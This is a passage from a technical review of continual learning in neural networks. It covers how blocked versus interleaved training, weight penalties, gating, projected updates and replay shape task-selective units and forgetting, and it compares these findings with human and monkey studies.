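During a block of task A, the cue for task A is always 1 and the cue for task B is always 0. The weight on task A's cue, c_A, therefore receives the same updates as the bias and acts as a second bias, while the weight on task B's cue, c_B, receives no updates. The network can solve the task with any split between c_A and the bias, including one that doesn't use the cue.

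Suppose the unit above finishes the first block with c_A and its bias at 0.5 and c_B still at zero. A picture on the right gives a total of 2 under cue A and 1.5 under cue B, while a picture on the left gets no response under either cue. So when task B begins, the unit still responds only to pictures on the right.

At first, task B lowers c_B, as it does under interleaved training. But it also lowers the bias by the same amount and changes the weights from the picture, which both tasks use, and there are no trials of task A to restore them. Once the unit has shifted to responding to upper pictures, every picture that activates it has a positive reward, so c_B starts to rise, as c_A did in the first block. The unit can end up with two positive cue weights and respond to height under either cue.

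A unit could in principle keep its old role by accident if it fell silent under cue B before training changed it, but Flesch and colleagues found no such task-selective units in their simulations. Across the hidden layer, the two sets of cue weights became anticorrelated under interleaved training but not under blocked training. Flesch and colleagues conclude that blocked networks don't build gates because a network training on one task at a time doesn't need the cue. Blocked networks kept both tasks when the researchers set opposite cue weights by hand or added a Hebbian rule (one that strengthens connections between units active together) to produce them. This is good evidence that the missing gates caused the forgetting.

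### When forgetting looks like sharing

FTV does not measure what a unit encodes, which matters in the blocked network. A unit that has come to encode vertical position under both cues can have the same task variances, and so the same FTV of zero, as a unit that both tasks actually use.

| Unit and network | Task variance in A | Task variance in B | FTV | Accuracy in A | Accuracy in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
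| Gated unit, both tasks learned | 0.8 | 0 | +1 | 100% | 100% |
| Shared unit, both tasks learned | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Unit that follows height, task A forgotten | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 50% | 100% |

A blocked network has one task left and performs it under two cues. Its FTVs therefore peak around zero, and an analyst who saw only the FTVs might wrongly conclude that blocked training encourages units to serve several tasks.

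The opposite mistake can also occur, because a leftover cue weight can make a unit look partly selective for one task. Suppose the picture contributes −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2 to the unit's input, from bottom to top, and the cue adds 1 in task A and nothing in task B. After the ReLU, the responses are 0, 0, 1, 2 and 3 in task A and 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2 in task B. The task variances are 1.36 and 0.64, which gives an FTV of 0.36, even though the unit responds to vertical position in both tasks and does not encode task A's rule.

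Researchers need to interpret selectivity alongside performance, preferably with separate scores for congruent and incongruent pictures. They should also measure the units at the end of each block, since a unit may have had a role in task A at the switch and lost it later. Lesions help when the network can still perform both tasks, but if it has forgotten task A and scores 50 per cent on it, a lesion can lower that score little or not at all.

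The same problem limits the blob experiment. It compares networks that perform two tasks (20 per cent) with networks that perform only one (none). It shows that unprotected blocks fail to produce or preserve task-selective units, but it can't show whether a network that learned the tasks in blocks and remembered both would use more shared units than one trained on interleaved tasks.

### Pairs of tasks that agree or conflict

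Networks trained on some pairs of tasks in blocks retain the first task even when nothing protects it. In *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*, Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks on pairs drawn from four decision-making tasks like those in the 20-task network. Each task depended on one of two modalities, with or without distracting stimuli in the other.

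Proca and colleagues call a pair of tasks congruent if both depend on the same modality and incongruent if they depend on different ones. (Above, these terms described pictures.) They trained networks on each pair either sequentially or interleaved, with no method to prevent forgetting. For congruent pairs, the two schedules gave similar accuracy. For incongruent pairs, sequential training caused some forgetting and lower accuracy.

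The researchers did not count task-selective units. They measured synergy, the information that a set of neurons provides jointly but that no smaller part of the set provides. For two neurons X₁ and X₂ and a target Y, such as the activity of the next layer, the total information splits into four parts:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic

If Y is 1 exactly when two random binary neurons X₁ and X₂ differ, then neither neuron alone gives any information about Y, but together they determine it. The whole bit of information is therefore synergistic. If Y equals X₁, the whole bit is unique to X₁. Proca and colleagues computed synergy for every pair of neurons in a layer and averaged the results.

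Interleaved training produced more synergy than sequential training for incongruent pairs, but not for congruent ones. Among interleaved networks, those that learned incongruent pairs had more synergy. The researchers link synergy to the ability to combine sources of information flexibly. But the sequential networks with low synergy were also the ones that had forgotten a task, so the difference between schedules is ambiguous in the same way as the blob result.

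It might also seem to contradict the blob result, in which Flesch and colleagues found that interleaving increases specialisation. Proca and colleagues suggest that a network with separate neurons for each task would use unique or redundant information, while one that reuses neurons across tasks would use synergistic information. By that interpretation, interleaving increases reuse.

Two units can be perfectly task-selective and still be highly synergistic, so more synergy does not imply fewer specialised units. Suppose one unit fires only for "accept" in task A, another fires only for "accept" in task B, and the network accepts if either fires. If both tasks and both answers are equally common, the two units together carry one bit about the answer, and each alone carries about 0.31 bits. Both redundancy measures that Proca and colleagues used would classify 0.31 bits of the pair's information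 as redundant, none as unique, and the other 0.69 bits as synergistic.

Synergy can rise during sequential training, depending on what the new task demands as well as on the schedule. Proca and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train agents in a simulated 3D environment to choose a direction based on the types of barrier around them. Synergy rose when the agents moved from a task with two relevant barriers to one with three, even though they never fully mastered the new task. It did not rise when later tasks only lengthened the walk to the reward.

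### Reusing old units or recruiting new ones

Similarity between tasks can also make forgetting worse. In *Maslow's Hammer for Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lee, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues (2022) tried to explain why forgetting often peaks when tasks are moderately similar. They used a teacher-student set-up, in which a fixed "teacher" network generates the correct answers and a "student" network learns to reproduce them. Each of the two tasks had its own teacher with one hidden unit. The student had two hidden units, enough to learn both tasks, and a separate set of output weights for each task, but it received no task cue.

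The similarity V is the overlap between the two teachers' input weights, from 0 when they are perpendicular to 1 when they are identical. During the first task, one student unit aligned with the first teacher and the other stayed almost inactive. What happened after the switch depended on V:

- **Identical tasks.** The student kept using the trained unit, which moved briefly and then returned to its old solution. The spare unit stayed largely inactive.
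- **Perpendicular tasks.** The spare unit learned the new task, and the trained unit hardly moved.
- **Intermediate tasks.** The student used both units, so the trained unit moved away from the first task's solution.

Lee and colleagues describe forgetting as a trade-off between reusing old units and activating new ones. When tasks are more similar, the trained unit moves faster just after the switch, but complete reuse would do less damage. As a rough illustration, suppose the amount of reuse is V, which rises with task similarity, and the damage from complete reuse is 1 − V. Forgetting is then V(1 − V), which is 0.09 when V is 0.1 or 0.9 but 0.25 when V is 0.5, so it is greatest at intermediate similarity. The real curves may have different shapes, but they combine in the same way.

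Two-layer networks that classified images of clothing showed a similar pattern. The researchers made the second dataset by blending the first with a new one, and measured each unit's importance by silencing it. One or two units dominated the first task, and the more similar the second task was, the more it generally relied on the same units. The researchers measured importance for the first task when training switched to the second, so later forgetting could not distort this measurement. Even when overlap is high, a unit may have served one task and then the other, so it doesn't necessarily serve both at the end of training.

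The blob tasks interfere with each other even though, by this account, their perpendicular rules and the network's 100 hidden units should keep them safe. The likely reason is that they share an output. Lee and colleagues' student could learn the second task with new output weights and leave the first set alone. In the blob network, a unit that signals "right" feeds the same output unit in both tasks, so it pushes the network to accept a lower right picture that it should reject in task B. Without a gate, the network has to cancel or overwrite that contribution, even if it has spare units.

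*Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference* (Holton, Braun and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence of the same trade-off at the population level. In task A, networks learned where six plants belonged on a ring in summer and in winter, with a fixed angle between the two locations. Task B used six new plants, and its angle was either the same as in task A or different by 30 or 180 degrees.

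With a 30-degree difference, the networks learned task B quickly but then applied its angle to the plants from task A. With a 180-degree difference, they learned more slowly at first but still used the old angle for task A's plants. Hidden activity for the two tasks occupied a shared subspace (a set of directions) when the angles were similar and separate subspaces when they were very different. The main networks were linear, but ReLU networks behaved the same way. People showed the same trade-off, as those who switched to a similar angle transferred more and suffered more interference. Since different units can contribute to the same subspace, these results do not show how many units were task-selective.

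Proca and colleagues found forgetting in the less similar pairs, while Holton and colleagues found it in the more similar ones, but "similar" means different things in the two studies. Proca and colleagues' congruent tasks use the same modality and the same comparison, so the old solution still works. In Holton and colleagues' similar tasks, the angle is 30 degrees off, which is close enough for the network to reuse its old representation even though the old answer is now wrong. Forgetting depends on whether the new task can reuse the old solution without changing it.

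The first block can also hinder later mixed training. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues added examples from the first task throughout training on the second. This worked very well for identical and perpendicular tasks, but moderately similar tasks remained difficult even with the most frequent replay. For those tasks, a strong penalty on changing important weights preserved the first task better, because it pushed the student towards using its spare unit. Resetting the whole network at the switch and then interleaving the tasks also led to better performance on both than interleaving from the trained network.

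## What happens when old tasks are protected while new ones are learned?

Protecting earlier tasks during sequential training can preserve them, but the effect on individual units depends on what the method holds fixed. When researchers penalised changes to important weights, units shared between two conflicting tasks became more common. When they used the task cue to switch units on and off, many units became task-selective. Other methods protect directions of population activity or the network's answers to old examples, neither of which determines what individual units do.

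### Penalising changes to important weights

The 20-task study also trained networks on seven of its tasks in sequence: go, delayed go, two decision tasks that each used one modality, a decision task that combined both, and two context tasks. Each task received 400,000 trials. The two single-modality tasks shared a block so that the network would not favour one modality, and the two context tasks also shared a block.

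From the second block onwards, the researchers added a penalty to the loss:

L = L_task + c Σ_k Ω_k (θ_k − θ̃_k)²

Here θ_k is a weight, θ̃_k is its value at the end of the previous block, Ω_k is its importance for earlier tasks, and c sets the overall strength of the penalty. The importance is

Ω_k = Σ_ν ω_k(ν) / (Δθ_k(ν)² + ξ)

where ν runs over the earlier tasks, ω_k(ν) is the reduction in loss that the weight contributed during task ν, Δθ_k(ν) is how far the weight moved, and ξ is a small constant that keeps the ratio from becoming too large. Multiplying a weight's gradient by its change at each step gives its approximate effect on the loss, and adding up these effects over the block gives ω. This method is called synaptic intelligence.

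Suppose two weights each moved by 0.5 during the first task, but the first weight's movement reduced the loss by 0.1 and the second's by only 0.001. With ξ at 0.01, the value the researchers used, their importances are about 0.385 and 0.004. Moving the first weight by 0.3 in the next block adds about 0.035 to the loss, a hundred times as much as moving the second by the same amount. Training on the new task therefore mainly changes weights that mattered little before.

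The penalty substantially improved retention. After learning five more tasks, for example, networks could still perform delayed go well. However, they learned the context tasks much more slowly. The researchers also had to make the decision tasks easier, by increasing the difference in strength between the competing stimuli tenfold, and they replaced Softplus with ReLU. None of the seven tasks required a response away from the stimulus, so the experiment did not test whether the penalty could preserve a rule while the network learned the opposite one.

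The researchers then computed the FTV of each unit for the two context tasks. Without the penalty, the distribution had three strong peaks, like the one in the 20-task network. With the penalty, it had a strong peak in the middle and only minor peaks at the ends, so many more units varied to a similar degree in both tasks.

### Separating order from protection

The shift toward shared units in the FTV distribution is an effect of protecting old tasks, not of training order alone. Networks trained without the penalty learned the same tasks in the same order, and their FTV distribution still had three peaks. With or without the penalty, the two context tasks were also interleaved in the final block rather than learned one after the other.

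Partially plastic networks, in which only some of the connections could change during training, also had mainly one FTV peak, so the result does not depend on how synaptic intelligence estimates importance.

| Training | Restriction on weights | FTVs for the context tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tasks interleaved | None | Three peaks |
| Seven tasks in sequence | None | Three peaks |
| Seven tasks in sequence | Penalty on important weights | Strong middle peak, minor side peaks |
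| Partially plastic network | Some weights fixed | Mainly one peak |

Forgetting is unlikely to explain the difference. The networks without the penalty forgot more of the earlier tasks, so they may have had fewer to accommodate, but the interleaved networks performed all 20 tasks and still had three peaks.

Incomplete learning is a more serious concern. A network can score about 75 per cent on the context tasks by ignoring the cue, which makes its units respond similarly in both tasks. The researchers excluded networks that scored below 80 per cent, but a network just above this threshold could still rely heavily on this shortcut. The penalty slowed learning of these tasks, so it could have enlarged the middle peak by leaving networks more reliant on the shortcut. Comparing networks with equal accuracy would test this.

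The penalty did not directly prevent gating, because the network could freely change the weights from the context tasks' cues in the final block. Those cues had been off during the earlier blocks, apart from slight noise, so their weights had contributed almost nothing to learning and had almost no importance. But a cue only shifts a unit's total input, which does not change how strongly the unit weighs each modality. If a unit already combines both modalities because the previous block required it, silencing it in one context does not make it selective for one modality in the other context. That would require changing its weights for the modalities, which the penalty protects. The network may therefore have kept its combined units and learned to use them in both contexts, but the researchers did not test this explanation.

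### The match with monkey recordings

The researchers compared their networks with recordings from the frontal eye field, a prefrontal area involved in eye movements, in two macaques. The animals performed similar context tasks, judging either the motion or the colour of a stimulus. Their FTVs mainly formed a single broad hump, as in the protected and partially plastic networks. The researchers suggest that an adult brain may not develop the best circuit for its current tasks because it must also preserve old memories.

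Noise weakens this comparison, because it pulls FTVs towards zero. If noise adds the same amount n to a unit's measured variance in each task, then

FTV = (TV_A − TV_B) / (TV_A + TV_B + 2n)

If noise added 0.5 to each task variance, a perfectly selective unit with true variances of 1 and 0 would have a measured fractional task variance (FTV) of 0.5 instead of 1. The researchers could switch off the noise in their networks but not in the monkeys, so they reduced it by merging 36 stimulus conditions into four and averaging over trials. They used shuffled data to estimate how much noise remained.

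Networks can also produce a single central peak without any protection, as the interleaved Tanh networks did. The monkey recordings are therefore consistent with weight protection but don't establish it as the cause.

Other recordings show more separation between tasks. A review by Flesch and colleagues describes an experiment in which macaques sorted morphed images of animals by two schemes. About 29 per cent of prefrontal neurons became active during only one scheme, and 2 per cent during both. These percentages count active neurons, so they are not directly comparable with FTVs, but they suggest that shared units are not the norm everywhere in the prefrontal cortex.

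### Setting the gates by hand

Blocked training can produce task-selective units if the network has gates. In the blob experiment, Flesch and colleagues gave half the hidden units a weight of +1 from task A's cue and −1 from task B's, and the other half the reverse. They trained the remaining weights on task A and then on task B. The networks no longer forgot task A and developed task-selective units for both tasks. Their population activity formed the same two perpendicular lines as in the interleaved networks.

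The gates protect task A because the units reserved for it are inactive during task B, and gradient descent doesn't change the weights of an inactive ReLU unit. A tiny change to the unit's input weights leaves it inactive, so the gradient for those weights is zero. The gradient for its output weight is proportional to its activity, so it is also zero. This method doesn't require estimating which weights are important.

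The protection fails if any picture's input to a unit is larger than the amount the gate subtracts. Suppose a unit's bias is zero and training on task A makes some pictures contribute 1.3 to its total. In task B, the cue subtracts 1, leaving 0.3. The unit is still active, so training on task B will change its weights.

This experiment shows that gates can prevent forgetting, but it is weaker evidence about what blocked training does to units, because the researchers assigned each unit to a task before training began. The network learned only the details of what each unit encoded.

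### Learning the gates with Oja's rule

Flesch and colleagues also found a way for the network to develop the gates itself. After each step of gradient descent, they applied a Hebbian step to the weights from the cues. The simplest Hebbian rule changes a unit's weights by

Δw = η x y

where x is the list of inputs, y is the unit's total input and η is the learning rate. If y = w · x, the average change is ηCw, where C is the matrix of average products between pairs of inputs. The weights therefore grow fastest in the direction in which the inputs vary most, but they grow without limit.

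Oja's rule adds a decay term that stops this growth:

Δw = η y (x − yw)

The average change is zero when Cw = ⟨y²⟩w, where ⟨y²⟩ is the average of y², so w is an eigenvector of C. The weights settle on the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. If the inputs have a mean of zero, this eigenvector is their first principal component.

To apply this to the cues, suppose they are centred on zero, so that the pair of cue inputs is (0.5, −0.5) in task A and (−0.5, 0.5) in task B. One input always rises when the other falls, so the first principal component gives them weights of opposite sign. For example, a unit might start with cue weights of 0.3 from A and 0.1 from B. Ignoring the picture, the updates are:

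| Task | Cue inputs | y | Change in weights, divided by η |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.1 | (0.047, −0.051) |
| B | (−0.5, 0.5) | −0.1 | (0.047, −0.051) |

Both tasks raise the weight from A and lower the weight from B, until they reach about 0.71 and −0.71. If a unit starts with a larger weight from B, its weights move the opposite way. The rule therefore divides the units between the tasks without anyone assigning them. In the full network, y also includes the picture's contribution, which links each cue to units that carry relevant information.

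Centring the cues is a problem in blocked training because it gives the network information about task B before task B begins. The researchers therefore used cue inputs of (1, 0) during task A and (−0.5, 0.5) during task B. Suppose a unit finishes the first block with cue weights of 1 and 0. When task B starts, the cues contribute −0.5 to its total input, so the unit is silent unless the picture contributes more than 0.5. Oja's rule then lowers the weight from B's cue, which strengthens the gate. So the new cue inputs do part of the gating without Oja's rule, and a control network with the same inputs but no Hebbian step would show how much.

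With the Hebbian step, the networks learned both tasks in blocks and performed task A perfectly at the end. The weights from the two cues became anticorrelated, and the hidden layer divided into units for task A and units for task B.

The method needed careful tuning. The learning rate was 0.0377 for gradient descent, about 180 times the 0.00021 used for the Hebbian step. When the blocks were made longer without changing these rates, the networks forgot more of task A, possibly because imperfect gates let through small changes on each trial, which add up over a long block. With blocks twice as long, the networks still did better than those without the Hebbian step.

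The rule also works best when the cue is the largest source of variation in the input. The cue was the largest source in the blob pictures but not in the images of trees, where training remained unstable even after the researchers made the cue much stronger. The rule worked on the tree images once they applied the Hebbian step only to the cue weights. The blob paper describes this restriction as part of the main method in one place and as a separate simulation in another, so a replication should test both versions.

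All of these simulations used two tasks. Flesch and colleagues cite earlier work in which gating alone failed to prevent forgetting as the number of tasks grew, but adding a penalty for changing important weights solved the problem.

### When blocks produce more selective units than interleaving

In another version of the blob network, blocked training produced many more task-selective units than interleaved training. Flesch and colleagues built it to model people, who learned a similar pair of tasks better in blocks. They combined the Hebbian step with "sluggish" cues, which mix the current cue with those from earlier trials:

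cue used now = (1 − α) × current cue + α × cue used on the previous trial

The parameter α sets how much of the cue signal carries over from earlier trials. In a long block, the mixture soon becomes almost identical to the current cue. When the tasks are interleaved, the previous trial is equally likely to come from either task, so the average difference between the two tasks' cues shrinks from 1 to 1 − α. At an α of 0.8, a fifth of the difference remains.

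With very sluggish cues, 41.3 per cent of hidden units were task-selective after blocked training. After interleaved training, 99.4 per cent were task-agnostic, and the "diagonal" template fitted the population activity best. Plain networks showed the reverse. But the comparison changes more than the order of trials, because the Hebbian step protects task A in the blocked network and the sluggish cues make it harder for the interleaved network to tell the tasks apart.

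### Projecting updates into unused directions

Another approach protects directions of population activity. Duncker, Driscoll and colleagues (2020), in *Organizing recurrent network dynamics by task-computation to enable continual learning*, modified the updates to a recurrent network so that a new task could make only small changes along directions used by earlier ones. If G is the gradient for the network's input and recurrent weights W, their method replaces it with

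P_out G P_in

The matrix P_in filters the directions from which the weights read, and P_out filters the directions to which they write. To construct P_in, the researchers collected activity patterns from earlier tasks, with hidden units and external inputs listed together, as the columns of a matrix Z:

P_in = (I + ZZᵀ/α)⁻¹

Here I is the identity matrix and α is a small constant, unrelated to the α used for sluggish cues. If λ is the total squared activity along a principal direction of the old patterns, P_in multiplies updates along that direction by α/(α + λ). With α = 0.01, this shrinks updates to about 1 per cent of their size along a direction with λ = 1 and leaves them unchanged along an unused direction. P_out has the same form but uses WZ, the patterns the weights produced.

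Suppose earlier tasks used only the first of two input directions, and the new task's gradient would change a unit's weights by (0.4, 0.3). With perfect projection, the change becomes (0, 0.3). An old input of (1, 0) then has the same effect on the unit as before, while the unit's weighted sum for a new input of (1, 1) rises by 0.3. P_out similarly prevents the new task from driving activity along directions that earlier tasks relied on.

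Duncker and colleagues tested this method on four tasks. Two required the network to respond towards a stimulus and two away from it. In each pair, one task kept the stimulus visible, while the other required the network to remember it. Networks trained with ordinary gradient descent forgot earlier tasks when training moved to the opposite rule. Networks with projected updates maintained high performance on all four tasks, but those trained with synaptic intelligence or elastic weight consolidation, which both penalise changes to important weights, did not.

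The failure of synaptic intelligence is consistent with its success on the seven tasks above, where no task reversed an earlier rule. Weight protection may therefore work only for some task sequences.

The projected updates separated conflicting tasks. While the stimulus was on, activity lay along similar directions for tasks with the same rule and nearly perpendicular directions for tasks with opposite rules. The networks also learned a second task faster when it had the same rule as the first. Later training barely changed the states that organised activity in earlier tasks, rotating their subspaces by less than 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees).

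This doesn't imply that the units were task-selective, because two tasks can vary in perpendicular directions even when every unit has an FTV of zero, as the rotation example in the first section showed. P_in depends on the pattern of activity and doesn't favour directions that line up with individual units. The ReLU might still favour them, but confirming this would require a count of FTVs.

The method can also make some new tasks harder to learn. If a new input lies at an angle θ to the only direction earlier tasks used, perfect input projection reduces the effect of an update on that input to sin² θ of its original size. At 10 degrees, only 3 per cent remains. This is harmless if the old response is still correct, but it hinders learning if a similar input now needs a different response. *TRGP* (2022), which proposes a modified projection method, warns that orthogonal updates can compromise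 new tasks by restricting the changes available to them. In their review, Flesch and colleagues make the related point that strict separation in general prevents useful transfer as well as interference. They also note that storing and updating the projection matrix can take considerable memory and computation.

A network also has a limited number of perpendicular directions. *Continual Learning in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) points out that once the tasks together need more dimensions than there are hidden units, they can no longer occupy perpendicular subspaces. For example, 100 units can hold eight tasks that need 12 dimensions each, but not nine. Tasks that share some processing need fewer dimensions in total.

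The same paper argues that penalties on important weights can, in theory, also push tasks into perpendicular subspaces. This need not conflict with the middle FTV peak in the seven-task networks, because a penalty could separate two tasks at the population level while most units remain mixed. *Natural continual learning* (2021) combines weight penalties with projected updates and reports that each task develops its own population-level dynamics, which later training largely preserves.

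*Separating the what and how of compositional computation to enable reuse and continual learning* (Shan, Minni and Duncker, 2025) describes a newer method that lets tasks share parts of the network. A separate system infers which stage of a trial the network is in, such as viewing a stimulus or responding from memory. The recurrent weights are a sum of components, one for each stage, and the system strengthens those that fit the current stage. Two tasks that begin with the same kind of stimulus can therefore share a component, even if they need different components for the response. In the paper's comparison, this method reduced forgetting more than elastic weight consolidation or orthogonal projection. Because each component can involve many units, the method gates patterns of connections rather than individual units.

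### Replay and representational drift

Replay leaves all the weights free to change. In *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, Si and Qin (2026) used replay to study representational drift, in which the activity for a familiar task changes while performance remains stable. They trained recurrent networks of 256 Softplus units on 18 of the 20 cognitive tasks in sequence. Some networks had no protection, while others used replay, also training on 300 stored trials from each earlier task.

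Without protection, learning each new task largely overwrote the earlier ones, and accuracy on most of them fell close to chance. With replay, accuracy on learned tasks was at least 95 per cent in almost every test. The exceptions were brief. For example, accuracy on some go tasks fell immediately after the network learned tasks that required the opposite response.

After every block, the researchers presented the same trials from the first task and recorded the network's activity. They then measured how strongly the activity correlated between blocks. With replay, the correlations fell gradually as more tasks came between the two measurements. Across the maximum gap of 17 tasks, they were:

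| What the researchers compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Each unit's average activity during the trial | About 0.63 |
| The whole population's activity throughout the trial | 0.59 |
| The time course of each unit's activity | About 0.43 |

Each unit's average activity therefore changed less than the timing of its activity. In networks without protection, activity from distant blocks was almost uncorrelated, but these networks had also forgotten the first task. Only the replay networks drifted in the strict sense, because their performance remained stable.

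These results mean that a unit's role at the end of one block may change later, even if the network never forgets the task. Correlations can also fall when the population pattern only rotates, so a drop does not show how much of the underlying geometry changed. Replay might produce selectivity like that of interleaved training, because both train on old and new tasks together. Si and Qin did not test this, and they did not measure FTVs or count task-selective units.

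The same researchers compared more methods in convolutional networks that learned 20 image-classification tasks. Elastic weight consolidation with a strong penalty almost froze the networks' representations, but the networks learned later tasks poorly. The strength of the penalty, rather than weight protection in general, may therefore have caused the freezing. In the recurrent networks, elastic weight consolidation did not work reliably enough for a comparison.

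Si and Qin also combined replay with a penalty that kept the first task's representation close to its original form. As they strengthened this penalty, the representation drifted less and accuracy on the first task stayed the same, but accuracy on new tasks fell. A network can therefore retain a task without preserving the activity that first supported it, and holding that activity in place can make later learning harder.

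### Why protection methods have opposite effects on units

| Method | What it holds fixed | Result for units or populations |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on important weights | Connections that earlier tasks relied on | More units shared between the two context tasks |
| Gating | Units that the current cue silences | Separate units for each blob task |
| Projected updates | Directions that earlier tasks used | Separate directions for conflicting tasks, unit selectivity not counted |
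| Replay | Answers to stored examples | Activity drifts, unit selectivity not counted |

Gating produces task-selective units because it protects each task by silencing its units during the other task. A weight penalty instead preserves a unit's existing connections but leaves the unit active, so a later task can reuse it.

It therefore matters what a unit learned before the penalty applies. Before the context tasks, the seven-task networks learned several related decision tasks, including one that required both modalities, so they probably already had many units that carried information useful in both contexts. The blob network with hand-set gates started with small random weights and had learned no earlier tasks, so it had no such units to reuse.

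A weight penalty can also have the opposite effect. In a teacher-student experiment by Lee and colleagues, it pushed the student towards using its spare unit for a moderately similar task. Protecting weights may therefore increase sharing when existing units already suit the new task, and increase separation when they do not and spare units are available.

A direct test would train two groups of networks with the same design on the context tasks. One group would first learn to combine the two modalities, and the other would first learn tasks that use neither. If the explanation above is correct, the same weight penalty should produce a larger middle FTV peak in the first group, even when both groups reach the same accuracy.

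## Does it matter how often the tasks alternate?

How often tasks alternate changes what a network learns, but the direction of the effect depends on how the network keeps track of the task. Plain networks need frequent switching to avoid forgetting. If the task cue lags behind the task, frequent switching leaves fewer task-selective units. Networks with fast gates specialise more when each task is trained in longer blocks.

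Blocked and interleaved training are the two ends of one scale, the number of trials between task switches. Blocked training on two tasks has a single switch, halfway through. Random mixing of two equally common tasks produces runs averaging about two trials, since each trial has an even chance of being a switch.

### People who trained in blocks did better

In *Comparing continual task learning in minds and machines* (2018), Flesch, Balaguer and colleagues taught people two tasks with pictures of trees. In one garden, a tree's leafiness determined whether it would grow, and in the other, its branchiness did. Participants saw a garden and then a tree, chose whether to plant it, and learned the rules only from the points they won or lost.

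About 200 people took part in the first experiment. Each completed 400 training trials, half in each garden, and then 200 test trials that used new trees, gave no feedback and presented the gardens in random order. The four groups differed only in when the garden changed during training: after 200 trials, every 20 trials, every two trials, or at random.

The 200-trial group scored highest, although the random order of the test should have favoured the group that had trained that way. It outscored the random group by 0.47 standard deviations and the two-trial group by 0.80. On test trials where the garden had just changed, it outscored the random group by 0.43 standard deviations, even though it had seen only one change during training. The researchers included only people who scored above 55 per cent at test, so these figures do not show whether one schedule caused more people to fail completely.

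People who trained on frequent switches were more likely to use one diagonal boundary for both gardens. Flesch and colleagues compared a model that had a separate boundary for each garden with one that had a single boundary for both. The table gives the probability that the two-boundary model described more people in the group than the single-boundary model did. In a second version of the experiment, the correct boundaries were themselves diagonal, which made the rules hard to put into words.

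| Training schedule | Trials between switches | Ordinary rules | Diagonal rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| One switch | 200 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| Short blocks | 20 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| Pairs | 2 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| Random | About 2 | 0.65 | 0.17 |

With the diagonal rules, all four groups were about equally accurate at test. The 200-trial group had learned more accurate boundaries than the random group, but it also made more random errors. Test accuracy alone would therefore not have shown that the schedule affected what people learned.

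A deep convolutional network showed the opposite pattern from people who learned the ordinary rules. It mastered both tasks under interleaved training, but after blocked training it performed the first task at chance.

Prior knowledge may explain part of this difference. In another experiment, people arranged trees by similarity before they learned the tasks. Those who already organised the trees by leafiness and branchiness gained more from blocked training. To give the network similar knowledge, the researchers trained a second network to reconstruct tree pictures from two numbers, which came to represent leafiness and branchiness. Starting the original network from these features reduced forgetting but did not eliminate it.

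Blocked training also helps people outside picture classification. In *Blocked training facilitates learning of multiple schemas* (2024), people read 200 short stories and predicted what would happen next. The location at the start of each story indicated which of two patterns it would follow.

### A task cue that lags behind the task

To explain why interleaving hurts people, Flesch and colleagues proposed the "sluggish" cue from the previous section, which mixes the current cue with the cue used on the previous trial, the latter with weight α. With an α of 0.8 and a clear cue on the first trial, three alternating trials give:

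| Trial | Task | True cue | Cue received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 2 | B | (0, 1) | (0.80, 0.20) |
| 3 | A | (1, 0) | (0.84, 0.16) |

On trial 2, the network should perform task B, but the cue it receives still mostly indicates task A. On trial 3, the true cue switches back to task A, and the received cue barely changes.

Longer runs give the cue time to adjust to the new task, because the share left over from the old task shrinks by a fifth on every trial, to about 1 per cent after 20 trials. Averaged over training, the difference between the cues for the two tasks is 0.98 with one switch after 200 trials, about 0.6 with a switch every 20 trials, 0.20 in random order, and 0.12 with a switch every two trials. Switching every two trials blurs the cue more than random order does because the trial two steps back always comes from the other task. People in the two-trial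 group also had a larger deficit than those in the random group, though this could be chance.

The blur prevents gating. Consider again the unit that responds to blobs on the right. With clear cues, showing its two active pictures under each cue changed its weight from task A's cue by +0.071 and its weight from task B's cue by −0.029. In random order with an α of 0.8, the cue averages (0.6, 0.4) in task A and (0.4, 0.6) in task B, so each weight receives part of the other's update:

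Δc_A = 0.6 × 0.071 − 0.4 × 0.029 = +0.031
Δc_B = 0.4 × 0.071 − 0.6 × 0.029 = +0.011

The difference between the updates falls to a fifth of its original size. The weight from task B's cue also rises instead of falling, so the unit stays active in both tasks.

A network that cannot tell the tasks apart does best by responding to the average reward. If the reward for accepting a blob is x in task A and y in task B, the average is (x + y)/2. This is positive on one side of a diagonal line and negative on the other, so the diagonal boundary is the best single rule for both tasks.

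Flesch and colleagues tested 20 values of α from 0 to 0.95 in interleaved networks. As α increased, the proportion of task-selective units fell, as did accuracy, especially on incongruent pictures. The networks also moved from two boundaries to a single diagonal one. In networks that combined very sluggish cues with Hebbian gating, interleaved training gave task-agnostic units larger output weights than task-selective ones, so the output relied more on the shared units.

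This failure and forgetting give the same overall accuracy, so telling them apart requires a separate score for each task. On the 16 blob pictures that lie off both midlines, a diagonal boundary scores 75 per cent on each task, if ties count as half right. A network that has forgotten task A also averages 75 per cent across the two tasks.

The combined model reproduced the main human results after only 200 training trials per task. It did better after blocked training than after interleaved training, which distorted its boundaries more. However, its rate of random lapses differed between schedules, whereas people's did not in the same analysis. The researchers designed the model to explain this dataset, so the match is not an independent test of sluggish cues.

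People in the blocked group performed well when the gardens changed at random during the test, so any carry-over from the lag must mainly disrupt learning, not the use of rules people already know. In the original study, Flesch and colleagues suggested other explanations, including that blocks help people attend to the relevant feature, or that switching between reward rules generally takes extra processing.

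### Brain activity after blocked training

In the study of rich and lazy networks described earlier, Flesch and colleagues also scanned the brains of 32 people performing the two tree tasks. The participants had trained in blocks, and their accuracy rose from 64 per cent at baseline to 88 per cent in the scanner.

The orthogonal template fitted activity best in dorsolateral prefrontal, mid-cingulate and posterior parietal cortex. In these regions, activity varied with leafiness and branchiness along perpendicular directions, and each feature had a much weaker effect when it was irrelevant. Early visual cortex instead mainly reflected branchiness, whatever the task. In early visual cortex, a decoder trained on a feature when it was relevant could still decode it when it was irrelevant, but this did not work reliably in the other three regions.

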